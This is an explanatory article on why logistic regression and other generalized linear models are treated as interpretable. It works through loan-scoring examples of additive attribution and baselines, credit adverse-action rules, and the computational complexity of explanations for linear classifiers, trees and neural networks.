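# Why logistic regression and generalized linear models are considered intelligible, and how they serve as a standard for explaining opaque models

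## What logistic regression and generalized linear models are

Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the probability that something happens, such as a borrower defaulting on a loan or a patient developing diabetes. It multiplies each input by a fixed number, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. It is one of the generalized linear models, which are all based on a weighted sum of this kind. Machine learning researchers use these models as the standard example of a model that people can understand, and often contrast them with neural networks, which are much harder to follow.

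People often claim that they can see why a logistic regression gave its answer but not why a neural network did. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in computer science, questioned this claim in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015). To show how common the claim was, he searched Google for "neural network black box" and got 2,410,000 results, compared with 600,000 for "logistic regression black box". Most of the logistic regression pages mentioned the method only as the interpretable alternative.

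Institutions also act on the claim that logistic regression is intelligible. ICO's *Annexe 2*, a table of techniques from the British data-protection regulator, describes logistic regression as having a "good level of interpretability" and neural networks as "the epitome of 'black box' techniques". According to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call the claim folklore because the field has no principled definition of interpretability with which to check it. Whether the claim holds depends on what the models compute and on what someone asking "why" wants to know.

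### The three parts

A generalized linear model combines an outcome distribution, a linear predictor and a link function. The outcome distribution describes what sort of quantity the outcome is and how it scatters around its average. The linear predictor is the weighted sum:

η = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here x₁ to xₚ are the inputs for one case, β₁ to βₚ are their coefficients, and β₀ is the intercept, the value of the sum when every input is zero. The link function g relates this sum to μ, the expected outcome for a case with those inputs, so that g(μ) = η. The familiar regression models differ only in the distribution and the link, as Shalizi (2024), in *Generalized Linear Models and Generalized Additive Models*, sets out:

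| Model | Outcome | Distribution | Link function g(μ) | Variance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | a measurement | normal | μ, unchanged | constant |
| Logistic regression | yes or no | binomial, one trial | log(μ / (1 − μ)) | μ(1 − μ) |
| Poisson regression | a count with no fixed upper limit | Poisson | log μ | μ |

In logistic regression the expected outcome is simply the probability p of a "yes". The link function is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and solving for p gives the logistic formula:

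p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

Suppose a model predicts whether a student passes an exam from hours of study, with an intercept of −4.1 and a coefficient of 1.5. For a student who studies four hours, the linear predictor is −4.1 + 1.5 × 4 = 1.9, which the formula turns into a probability of about 0.87. For two hours, the linear predictor is −1.1 and the probability is about 0.25. The linear predictor can take any value, but the formula always returns a number between 0 and 1.

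The link function applies to the expected outcome, not to the outcome itself. Each recorded outcome is 0 or 1, and the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so transforming the outcomes would leave no finite values to fit a line to. Shalizi admits that this approach looks odd to anyone who has learned to transform the data first and then fit a line.

Nelder and Wedderburn's *Generalized linear models* (1972) united these models in one family. Statisticians already had several of them, but according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Generalized linear models*, they typically fitted all except the ordinary linear model with more demanding general-purpose maximum-likelihood methods. Nelder and Wedderburn showed that repeated weighted linear regression finds the maximum-likelihood coefficients (those that make the observed data most probable) for every model in the family. The procedure starts with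 a guess at the coefficients and computes the expected outcome for each case. From these it calculates an adjusted outcome and a weight for each case, then runs a weighted linear regression on them to get new coefficients. It repeats these steps until the coefficients settle. The paper illustrated the procedure with the normal, binomial, Poisson and gamma distributions. In 1974 Nelder coordinated a project to build GLIM, a program for fitting such models.

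### What the model adds up

Logistic regression multiplies each input by its own coefficient, adds the products, and converts the sum into a probability. Sebastian Raschka's *Why is logistic regression considered a linear model?* gives an example with inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with a coefficient of 0.5. The products are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5 and give a probability of 0.993. The same page says the outcome depends on "the sum of the inputs and parameters", a common short description that is slightly wrong, since adding the inputs and parameters together would give 12.

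In a logistic regression, the coefficient for blood pressure is in log-odds per unit of pressure, so multiplying it by the pressure gives an amount of log-odds. The same is true for temperature, so the two products can be added. This answers a serious objection to linear models in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020), which argues that a weighted sum of unlike quantities has little physical meaning, since no doctor adds blood pressure to temperature.

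Two parts of the objection still hold. Most doctors are unfamiliar with log-odds, and the size of a coefficient depends on the unit of its input. If a length is measured in metres instead of decimetres, its coefficient becomes ten times larger, while every prediction stays the same. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) states that the magnitude and sign of a weight "directly indicate contribution", but the reader also needs to know the unit and value of the input.

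The linear predictor does not multiply inputs together unless the modeller adds their product as an extra input. Each input therefore has its own term, and increasing it by one unit changes the linear predictor by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. This lets a person divide the linear predictor exactly among the inputs.

### A small network for comparison

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to work through both kinds of model by hand, and one of their worksheets shows a complete neural network. It has two inputs, a and b, followed by two hidden layers of three units each. Every unit begins as a logistic regression does, with a weighted sum and an intercept. It then passes the sum on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The second layer takes the three numbers from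 the first layer as its inputs, and a last weighted sum goes through the logistic formula. Barceló and colleagues write each layer as

h⁽ⁱ⁾ = f(h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾W⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾)

where h⁽⁰⁾ is the list of inputs, W⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the layer's weights, b⁽ⁱ⁾ its intercepts and f its fixed function. Take out the hidden layers and what remains is the linear model.

On the worksheet, a is −85 and b is −17. The first layer produces 206.54, 16.42 and 0. All three sums in the second layer are negative, so the layer outputs three zeros. The final sum is therefore just its intercept, −4.78, and the answer is no. Raising b by one changes nothing. If a is 10 instead and b is still −17, the same weights give a final sum of about 25.4, so the answer is yes, and raising b by one adds about 0.11 to the sum. No single number describes the effect of b in this network because that effect depends on a, which statisticians call an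 interaction.

All of the arithmetic in a network this small fits on a worksheet, so the network is not opaque. A model is opaque when a person cannot follow its computation or divide it into understandable parts, and networks become opaque as they gain units and layers. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) describes the effects of changing one input in such a network as "entangled with the values and interactions of other inputs". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still listed how to break a large network into interpretable parts as an unsolved question. There is no sharp line between transparent and opaque models. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a network without hidden layers could be considered transparent. Classifying linear regression as transparent and deep learning as opaque is partly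 a convention.

### What "why" can mean

Suppose a logistic regression gives a patient an 80 percent chance of diabetes. Her doctor might ask why the model gave her that number. Researchers call this a local question because it concerns one case and small changes to it. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model would ask a global question, such as how blood glucose or age affects the model's predictions across all patients. The patient probably wants to know why people like her get diabetes and whether eating less sugar would help. Those questions are about diabetes itself, and the model can only provide evidence about them.

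A logistic regression applies the same coefficients to every patient, so they explain both a single prediction (a local explanation) and the model as a whole (a global one). In a neural network, a local explanation may not apply to any other input. Lipton gives the example of a saliency map, which shows which pixels would most change an image classifier's output and may look very different if a single pixel is moved.

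The logistic regression has no such advantage in answering the patient's own question. Fitting either kind of model reduces prediction error, and an input can predict the outcome well because some unrecorded cause affects both the input and the outcome. Kovalerchuk and colleagues make a related distinction between "explainable" and "explained" models. Experts may understand what an explainable model computes and how to apply it to new cases without knowing why it should work. This was true of Kepler's laws before a physical theory explained them.

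### Lipton's case against the claim

Lipton's 2016 paper is the standard critique of the idea that linear models are inherently interpretable. He distinguishes three senses in which people call a model transparent, and Billa et al. still sort models by them a decade later. Simulatability means that a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand how the training procedure arrives at a model and can prove that it will.

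Linear models clearly do better on algorithmic transparency. Lipton notes that one can prove that their training converges to a unique solution, but deep learning offers no such guarantee. There are exceptions for linear models too. For example, if the inputs perfectly separate the yes cases from the no cases, the coefficients of an unrestricted logistic regression grow without limit. Lipton thinks the advantage of linear models can disappear on the other two senses of transparency.

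A linear model is no longer simulatable when it has too many inputs. What counts as "reasonable" time is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that it can vary by only a few orders of magnitude, and a linear model with a million inputs far exceeds that range. Naming the few largest terms doesn't help much. As Lipton argued in KDnuggets, the evidence in a genomics model may be spread thinly over all the inputs, in which case a summary of the top five would misdescribe the model. People seem to accept this limit in practice, since according to *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), the label "truly interpretable" typically goes only to linear models with a small number of non-zero weights.

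A linear model is no longer decomposable when its inputs mean nothing to a reader. Neural networks tend to use raw or lightly processed data. To match their accuracy, linear models often need inputs that engineers have combined, rescaled or compressed, and a coefficient on such an input is hard to explain. Even with plain inputs, coefficients can be fragile. In Lipton's example, the coefficient for flu vaccination changes sign depending on which other inputs are included. He concludes that linear models are not "intrinsically interpretable", and that a large enough one could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

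The AI Alignment Forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that causal and logical models are understandable mostly because of their variable names, and that the mathematics would work just as well if random strings replaced them. The same argument would apply to regression models. It is right about the mathematics, but in a regression on recorded data, the name "blood pressure" identifies what somebody measured and entered in that column, whereas a hidden unit in a network has no such record.

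### Holding the inputs fixed

A good reply to Lipton's comparison is that it changes both the type of model and the inputs. It compares a linear model that has very many or obscure inputs with a network that has few or plain ones. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, define "linear" relative to a fixed set of input features, and a comparison of transparency should also hold the features fixed.

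When both models take the same p inputs, the linear model has p + 1 parameters. A fully connected network with one hidden layer of k units has k(p + 1) parameters in that layer and k + 1 more to combine the results. With a million inputs and a hundred hidden units, the linear model has about one million parameters and the network about a hundred million, and each hidden unit does about as much arithmetic as the entire linear model. Engineered inputs are no easier to understand in a network. So with the same inputs, the linear model is at least as easy to simulate and to take apart, though this advantage may matter little when both models are very large. A commenter on the forum post observes that 5 parameters are obviously easier to interpret than 5,000, but that a model with a trillion parameters is no more interpretable in any useful sense than one with a quadrillion.

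Slack and colleagues made this comparison at small scale, training a logistic regression and a network on the same synthetic data with at most five inputs. Of 930 participants, 592 correctly worked out the logistic regression's answer and 556 the network's, a difference that could easily be chance. Guessing would have given about 465 correct answers for each. The gap widened when the researchers changed one input and asked for the new answer without a full recalculation, with 579 participants right for the logistic regression and 499 for the network.

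The reply does not fully answer Lipton's argument. Someone choosing a model for a hospital can also choose its inputs, and if a linear model reaches the required accuracy only with obscure inputs, then choosing that model means accepting those inputs. Lipton cites his own work on clinical time series where this happened, but how often it happens depends on the data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) maintains that for structured data with naturally meaningful inputs, there is often no significant difference in performance between logistic regression and far more complex classifiers after preprocessing. On such problems, a modeller can use a linear model with plain inputs. Lipton's trade-off matters most for images, free text and dense streams of measurements, where a single raw input means little by itself.

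## How a weighted sum divides a prediction among its inputs

Suppose a lender uses logistic regression to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. The linear predictor, in log-odds of default, is

η = −2.0 + 0.8 × missed payments + 0.3 × debt ratio − 0.1 × years in the job

where the debt ratio (debt payments as a share of income) is in units of ten percentage points. One applicant has missed two payments, has a debt ratio of 40 percent and has spent five years in her job. Her linear predictor is −2.0 + 1.6 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, which corresponds to a default probability of about 0.57. A reference applicant has no missed payments, a debt ratio of 30 percent and the same five years in his job. His linear predictor is −1.6 and his probability about 0.17.

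The gap between them is 1.9. She has two more missed payments than he has, at 0.8 each, which accounts for 1.6. Her debt ratio is one unit higher, which accounts for 0.3. Years in the job account for nothing because they are equal. The three amounts add up to 1.9 with nothing left over. (The gap in probability does not divide this simply, because the logistic formula is not a straight line.)

Each of these amounts is a contribution, meaning the amount one input adds to the linear predictor for one case, measured from a baseline, which here is the reference applicant. We can check the contributions by starting with his record and changing one input at a time until it matches hers. Changing the missed payments adds 1.6 whether or not the debt ratio has already changed. Three inputs can be changed in six different orders, and twenty inputs in about 2.4 quintillion, but every order gives the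 same contributions in an additive model, where each term depends on only one input.

### Why the division is unique

The contributions 1.6 and 0.3 may seem like just one convention among many. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) examines three conditions that researchers often place on contributions. The contributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. An input that never affects the output must get zero. And if a model is the sum of two others, each input's contribution must be the sum of its contributions in those two models.

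In a model that consists only of the missed-payments term, the other inputs never affect the prediction, so they get zero, and missed payments must get the whole change of 1.6. The same argument works for the debt term and the job term. The loan model is the sum of these small models and a constant, so its contributions must be 1.6, 0.3 and 0. The argument doesn't require the terms to be straight lines, so it also covers models with a curve for each input.

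Taimeskhanov and Garreau themselves find the first two conditions "overly restrictive" and drop them. They object that in smooth models the three conditions together push every method towards one simple recipe, which multiplies each input by the model's slope and has known faults on image classifiers. This objection is reasonable for complex models but matters little for a linear one, where the slope times the change in input is exactly the right answer.

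### What an interaction does to the division

Now suppose that missed payments are worse for people who are already deep in debt. The lender adds a term to the model, 0.2 × missed payments × debt ratio. The reference applicant still gets −1.6, since he has no missed payments, but the woman's linear predictor rises from 0.3 to 1.9. The gap is now 3.5, and its division depends on which input changes first:

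| Order of change | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 2.8 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Debt ratio first | 3.2 | 0.3 | 3.5 |

If the missed payments change first, the debt ratio is still three units, and the change adds 1.6 + 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 2.8. If they change second, the debt ratio is already four units, and the change adds 1.6 + 0.2 × 2 × 4 = 3.2. The difference of 0.4, or 0.2 × 2 × 1, arises only when both inputs change and can't be attributed to either one alone.

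Both rows of the table satisfy all three conditions, so the conditions no longer determine a single division. The explanation method SHAP is based on the idea of averaging the two orders, which here gives 3.0 and 0.5. The average is a sensible compromise, but someone has to choose it, whereas getting 1.6 and 0.3 required no choice.

The same problem arises when checking an explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss infidelity, which is the average squared error from using one weight per input to predict how the output changes when the inputs change. For the original loan model, the coefficients predict every change in log-odds exactly, so their infidelity is zero whichever changes are tested. With the interaction, no set of weights can predict every change exactly. The model's slopes at the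 woman's record, 1.6 per missed payment and 0.7 per unit of debt, predict a gap of 3.9 to the reference applicant, but the true gap is 3.5. The weights' accuracy then depends on which changes are tested. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity and two other common measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

If there is only one interaction, the lender can report 2.8 for missed payments alone, 0.3 for debt alone and 0.4 for the two together. But a model with 100 inputs has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, and a neural network can use any of them. The network's output for an applicant is as definite as a logistic regression's, but the share due to her debt is undefined until somebody picks a rule for dividing the interactions among the inputs. The main advantage of an additive model over an opaque one is that it defines each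 input's share without such a rule.

### Additive in the inputs, linear in the parameters

The model with the interaction is still a logistic regression. The lender's software multiplies two columns of data to make a third and estimates a coefficient for it as it does for any other column. Statisticians call such a model linear because, for any given applicant, the linear predictor is a weighted sum of the coefficients. This linearity in the parameters is a much weaker property than additivity in the inputs.

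A model with 100 inputs and a term for every input, pair and triple has 166,750 coefficients and an intercept. It is linear in its parameters, and with enough data the repeated weighted regression of Nelder and Wedderburn would fit it. Its linear predictor divides exactly among the terms, but there is no unique way to divide it among the 100 inputs, which are what an applicant would ask about.

A model can also be additive in its inputs without being linear in its parameters. If the lender replaced 0.8 × missed payments with 0.8 × (missed payments)^γ and estimated the exponent γ from the data, the usual procedure for fitting generalized linear models would no longer apply directly, but the contributions would still be unique. So the claim that a model is understandable because it is linear depends on the kind of linearity, since only additivity in the inputs supports the exact division.

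### Baselines and units

The original loan model has no interaction, but its contributions still depend on the baseline. Here are the woman's contributions measured from four baselines. The averages are invented. The lender refuses anyone whose linear predictor is above −0.5.

| Baseline (missed payments, debt ratio, years in job) | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Years in job | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
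| All zero | 1.6 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| The reference applicant (0, 30%, 5) | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Average of applicants who narrowly passed (1.5, 20%, 5) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average of all applicants (0.5, 30%, 8) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The contributions in every row add up exactly, but they differ between rows because each row uses a different baseline. Her five years in the job count in her favour in the top row and against her in the bottom one, and her largest contribution is debt in one row and missed payments in the others. The third row shows what separates her from people who only just got a loan, and the fourth shows what separates her from the typical applicant. A baseline of zero is often the least useful, since for many inputs, such as age or blood pressure, nobody has a value of zero.

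Unlike coefficients, contributions do not depend on units. The debt coefficient is 0.3 per ten percentage points, 0.03 per percentage point and 3.0 if the ratio runs from 0 to 1, so ranking the three inputs by coefficient would put debt second, last or first, respectively. Debt's contribution relative to the reference applicant is 0.3 in every case, because the applicant's debt ratio differs from the reference by 1, 10 or 0.1 in those units.

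### Sums that fit in a person's head

An exact division is of little use to a reader who cannot keep track of it. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) gives two reasons to use linear models with few inputs and whole-number coefficients. First, people can handle only about seven items at once, give or take two, according to the psychologist George Miller. Second, people are poor at judging how three or more variables are associated. Linear models help by letting a reader compare coefficients, and whole numbers make the comparison easier. Both reasons are inferred from general psychology, and Miller's figure does not come from people reading models. Comparing coefficients also works only if the inputs have comparable units.

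Multiplying everything in the loan model by ten converts it to a points system without changing any prediction. Each missed payment adds 8 points, each ten percentage points of debt adds 3, and each year in the job subtracts 1. The lender refuses anyone with more than 15 points. The woman has 16 + 12 − 5 = 23 and the reference applicant has 9 − 5 = 4. A bank clerk could work out these scores without a calculator.

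Using smaller whole numbers would remove years in the job from the model, because the coefficients are roughly in the proportion 3, 1 and −0.3, and the last rounds to zero. For an applicant with twenty years in the same job, the rounded model would leave out a reduction of 2.0 in log-odds. Ustun and Rudin object to rounding coefficients after fitting for this sort of reason. Their method instead searches among models whose coefficients come from a permitted list, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10. It minimises the share of training cases the model gets wrong, plus a penalty for each input used. The modeller sets the penalty to the amount of training accuracy worth giving up to remove one input.

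Ustun and Rudin prove that a model restricted to a suitable list of permitted coefficients can match the training accuracy of any linear classifier. Short lists lose some accuracy, but they call the loss in their experiments "not that bad". These models normally return a yes or no. When the user needs a probability, Ustun and Rudin recommend a different measure of error, such as the one used in logistic regression.

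Lenders use a version of the weighted sum called a scorecard, which splits each input into ranges and assigns points to each range. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a conventional scorecard, in which each range gets a value based on how common it is among people who defaulted compared with people who did not. A logistic regression then supplies a coefficient for each input, and the range's value times that coefficient is the input's contribution to the score. The input's units no longer matter because an applicant is either in a range or not. But a range adds the same points for every applicant, regardless of their other inputs. Someone using 85 percent of their available credit gets the same points for it whether they have fifteen years of clean history or two years with recent late payments.

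A scorecard is easy to add up, but its individual entries can still be strange. In an example from *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014), a variable called ACT_CCSS_MAXDUE, apparently a measure of overdue payments, earns 59 points at zero, 45 above zero and up to one, 29 above one and up to four, and 37 above four. A missing value earns 71, more than any recorded one. If higher scores are better, as the rest of the pattern suggests, a customer who is far behind does better than one who is slightly less behind. Ustun and Rudin list a remedy: forcing each input's effect to run in the direction experts expect.

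Dividing a score among its inputs is different from dividing the information behind it. Sudjianto and Burakov imagine a credit file with two duplicate indicators of the same late payment. Whichever indicator the lender reads first provides all the evidence, and the other adds none. A scorecard could still give each indicator a fixed number of points. Those points would add up exactly and correctly account for the score, but they would not show how much each indicator reveals about the risk of default.

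### Reasons for refusing credit

A points total can also leave a refused applicant unsure what went wrong. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) contains a mock refusal in which an applicant's six numbers add up to 201, short of the 210 needed. The lowest of the six is 9, which looks like the culprit. But if nobody can earn more than 10 for that characteristic, it cost the applicant one point at most. To find the reason for the refusal, one needs to know what other people score. (The mock refusal also lists 39 points for men and 37 for women, and neither number is among the six. An applicant with a pencil could catch this, which is a real advantage of showing the sum.)

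Lenders in the United States have had to deal with this problem since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice containing either the specific reasons or, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a statement that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach the qualifying score, for example with "201 out of 210", is not enough.

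The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant learns which contributions were large but not their sizes or directions, both of which a scorecard could provide.

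The commentary also offers two ways to choose the reasons, each with a different baseline. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The last two rows of the table of baselines use these averages, but with the signs reversed, because lenders usually count points in the applicant's favour. The main reason for refusing the woman is her debt ratio by the first method and her missed payments by the second. Her years in the job would count against her only by the second. The lender may also use another method that gives substantially similar results.

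The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a later circular, the CFPB added that lenders using such models could not rely on the reasons printed on its sample forms when those were not the real reasons. The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). The withdrawal removed this guidance but did not change the regulation. The regulation has since been amended, but none of the 2026 amendments summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* concerns the reasons that lenders must give refused applicants.

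From January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The woman would learn that the lender looked at her debt, her missed payments and her job, but not how much each one counted.

Lenders with opaque models therefore still need to give reasons, and one way is to imitate the scorecard. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) compares a refused applicant with a reference point and divides the gap among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could change. In one example, the lender refuses anyone with a default probability above 0.25, and the applicant's is 0.294. The age of the applicant's credit history accounts for about 60 percent of the gap and recent credit inquiries for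 about 31 percent. The resulting notice is as short as one from a scorecard, but the percentages depend on both the averaging rule and the reference point. Shanklin and colleagues examined a similar procedure proposed by an American bank. They found that the purpose and form of the notices justify some of the procedure's choices, but that its mathematical properties do not determine the others.

The reference point can change the main reason for a refusal, even when the applicant's record and the model stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated a refused applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of her revolving credit, such as credit cards. Their model was a gradient-boosted ensemble, which adds up many small decision trees and can contain interactions. The main reason was the delinquency when she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly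 passed. It was her credit use when she was compared with people who had passed despite more similar delinquencies and who used 27 percent of their revolving credit on average. The main reason changed in the same way in a model with three coefficients and no interactions, so the ensemble's opacity was not the cause. A lender that replaces its ensemble with a scorecard no longer has to choose how to share out the interactions, but it still has to choose whom to compare an applicant with.

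## How hard explanations are to compute for each kind of model

A refusal notice can list debt and missed payments as the main reasons without showing whether those two facts were enough for a refusal. The woman in the loan example might ask whether the lender would have refused her whatever else was in her file, and how few things would have to be different for her to get the loan. Both questions have exact answers for any model that returns a yes or a no, including a neural network. Barceló and colleagues therefore compare models by how much computation the answers take, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of what is understandable.

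### Sufficient reasons and smallest changes

A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. The complete set of inputs always qualifies, so the useful question is how small the set can be. The smallest change is the minimum number of inputs whose values must change to reverse the decision.

For example, a linear classifier might have four yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and 0, with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. It outputs yes if the weighted sum is at least 6. When all four inputs are 1, the sum is 10, so the output is yes.

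We find the smallest sufficient reason by sorting the inputs by weight and fixing them one at a time, largest first, assuming all the others are 0. Fixing the first guarantees a sum of only 5, and any other single input guarantees less. Fixing the first two guarantees 8, so the smallest sufficient reason has two inputs. It is not unique, because the first input together with either of the last two guarantees exactly 6.

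To find the smallest change that reverses the decision, we switch inputs to 0, starting from the top. Switching the first is enough, because the other three add up to only 5. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that changing a single input can reverse a decision exactly when that input belongs to every sufficient reason for the decision. So every sufficient reason here must include the first input.

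Sorting works because the model is additive, so replacing a fixed input with one that has a larger effect never weakens the guarantee. A program that discards inputs in an arbitrary order can produce a longer explanation. If the threshold were 5, the first input would be a sufficient reason alone, but if the program discarded that input first, it would have to keep the other three, which add up to exactly 5.

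Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, extend the procedure to numerical inputs. They rank each input by the gap between its present term and the worst term possible within its permitted range. This gap is a contribution measured from a worst-case baseline. In the loan model, the woman's linear predictor is 0.8 above the lender's cut-off. If years in the job can go up to 10, five more years would lower the predictor by only 0.5, so her missed payments and debt ratio are a sufficient reason for the refusal. If years in the job can go up to 40, enough years would reverse the refusal, so only all three inputs together are a sufficient reason. Sufficient reasons therefore depend on the permitted range, much as contributions depend on the baseline.

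Counting changes to find the smallest one also leaves out how much effort each takes. One fewer missed payment and eight more years in the job each count as a single change, and either would get the woman her loan.

### Linear classifiers against networks

Interactions in a neural network leave no fixed ranking to sort by. The obvious method is to try every set of inputs. With 50 inputs there are about a quadrillion sets, and checking just one of them may mean trying every combination of the remaining inputs. Complexity theory asks whether a shortcut exists that works in every case. Barceló and colleagues obtained these results for models with yes-or-no inputs:

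| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the rest get a yes? | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

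Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Answering the first three questions about a linear classifier requires little more than sorting and adding.

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, here by changing the proposed inputs and running the network. But nobody knows a method that quickly finds an answer in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, here checking whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason, one counterexample quickly proves that the answer is no, but there is no known quick way to confirm that no counterexample exists. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem here requires searching through many sets, and checking even one of them is coNP-complete. A #P-complete problem requires counting the solutions, which researchers believe is harder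 still.

The proof for the smallest change starts from a well-known NP-complete problem about a map of roads and junctions. A guard at a junction can watch every road that meets there, and the problem is to find the fewest guards who can watch all the roads. Barceló and colleagues convert any such map into a network with one input per junction, which outputs yes when the guards cover every road. This is possible because ReLU units can imitate the logical operations "and", "or" and "not". If the starting input has no guards, the smallest change that produces a yes is to add the smallest set of guards that covers every road. A quick method for finding the smallest change for every network would therefore also solve the guard problem quickly for every map.

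A linear classifier cannot represent whether a set of guards covers every road, even on a map with two separate roads, one from A to B and one from C to D. Guards at A and C, or at B and D, cover both roads, but guards at A and B, or at C and D, cover only one. The two successful pairs have the same total weight as the two unsuccessful pairs, so no threshold can separate them. The value of a guard depends on where the other guards stand, which is an interaction.

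Linear classifiers lose their advantage on the counting question. In the example with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, fixing only the first input leaves eight combinations of the others, and seven of them get a yes. No known method quickly counts the combinations that get a yes when there are hundreds of inputs with long, irregular weights. Barceló and colleagues show that counting is quick if the weights are small whole numbers, as in a points system, because a program can tally how many combinations reach each total. A computer can also approximate the count efficiently for any linear classifier. Under standard assumptions, neither using small whole-number weights nor approximating the count makes the problem quick to solve for neural networks in general.

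Decision trees are a reason not to read the table as a ranking of readability. Finding the smallest sufficient reason in a tree is NP-complete, but people can easily follow a small tree from one question to the next. The answers along that path are already a sufficient reason, although a shorter one may exist. Barceló and colleagues present computational difficulty as a formal stand-in for interpretability, without calling it the definitive measure.

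### Which inputs ever matter

Someone assessing a whole model might want a set of inputs that is sufficient in every case, meaning that the other inputs never affect a decision. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest such set is coNP-complete for linear classifiers, although finding the smallest sufficient set for a single case is easy.

Whether an input ever affects the decision depends on the threshold as well as the weights. With weights 5, 3, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 6, every input matters in some case. If the threshold is 3, the last two inputs never matter, even though their weights are not zero, because either of the first two reaches the threshold alone and the last two cannot reach it together. Checking whether an input ever matters requires finding out whether some combination of the others has a total below the threshold that reaches it when that input's weight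 is added. This is easy with four inputs but can be very hard with many.

The same question is also coNP-complete for multilayer networks, so it is in the same complexity class with or without hidden layers. Once a lender turns the linear predictor of a logistic regression into a yes-or-no decision, the coefficients no longer show directly which inputs can change the outcome.

### Additive models with curves

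A generalized additive model (GAM) can replace each straight-line term with a curve. The sorting procedure still works, and the only new step is finding the worst point on each input's curve. A program then measures how far the sum would fall if each input moved to its worst point, and fixes the inputs with the largest falls first.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that how hard an additive model's explanations are to compute depends on its curves. A program can find a curve's lowest point by trying every value if each input has only a few, or by calculating it directly if the curves are splines, which are made of simple polynomial pieces joined together. In both cases, finding the smallest sufficient reason and the smallest change takes polynomial time.

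Some GAMs use a small neural network or an ensemble of trees to compute each curve. If their inputs can take any value in a range, finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete, as it is for ordinary networks. Finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes coNP-hard, which is still easier than for an unrestricted network. A curve with only one input can be this hard to search because it can have an enormous number of dips. In the proof, different values of that input represent different combinations of many yes-or-no inputs.

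The same paper finds that computing SHAP's averages takes polynomial time for the score of a GAM with splines, but is #P-complete for the yes-or-no decision based on that score. An input's effect on the decision depends on how close the other inputs have brought the score to the threshold, so the threshold creates interactions between inputs even when the score has none.

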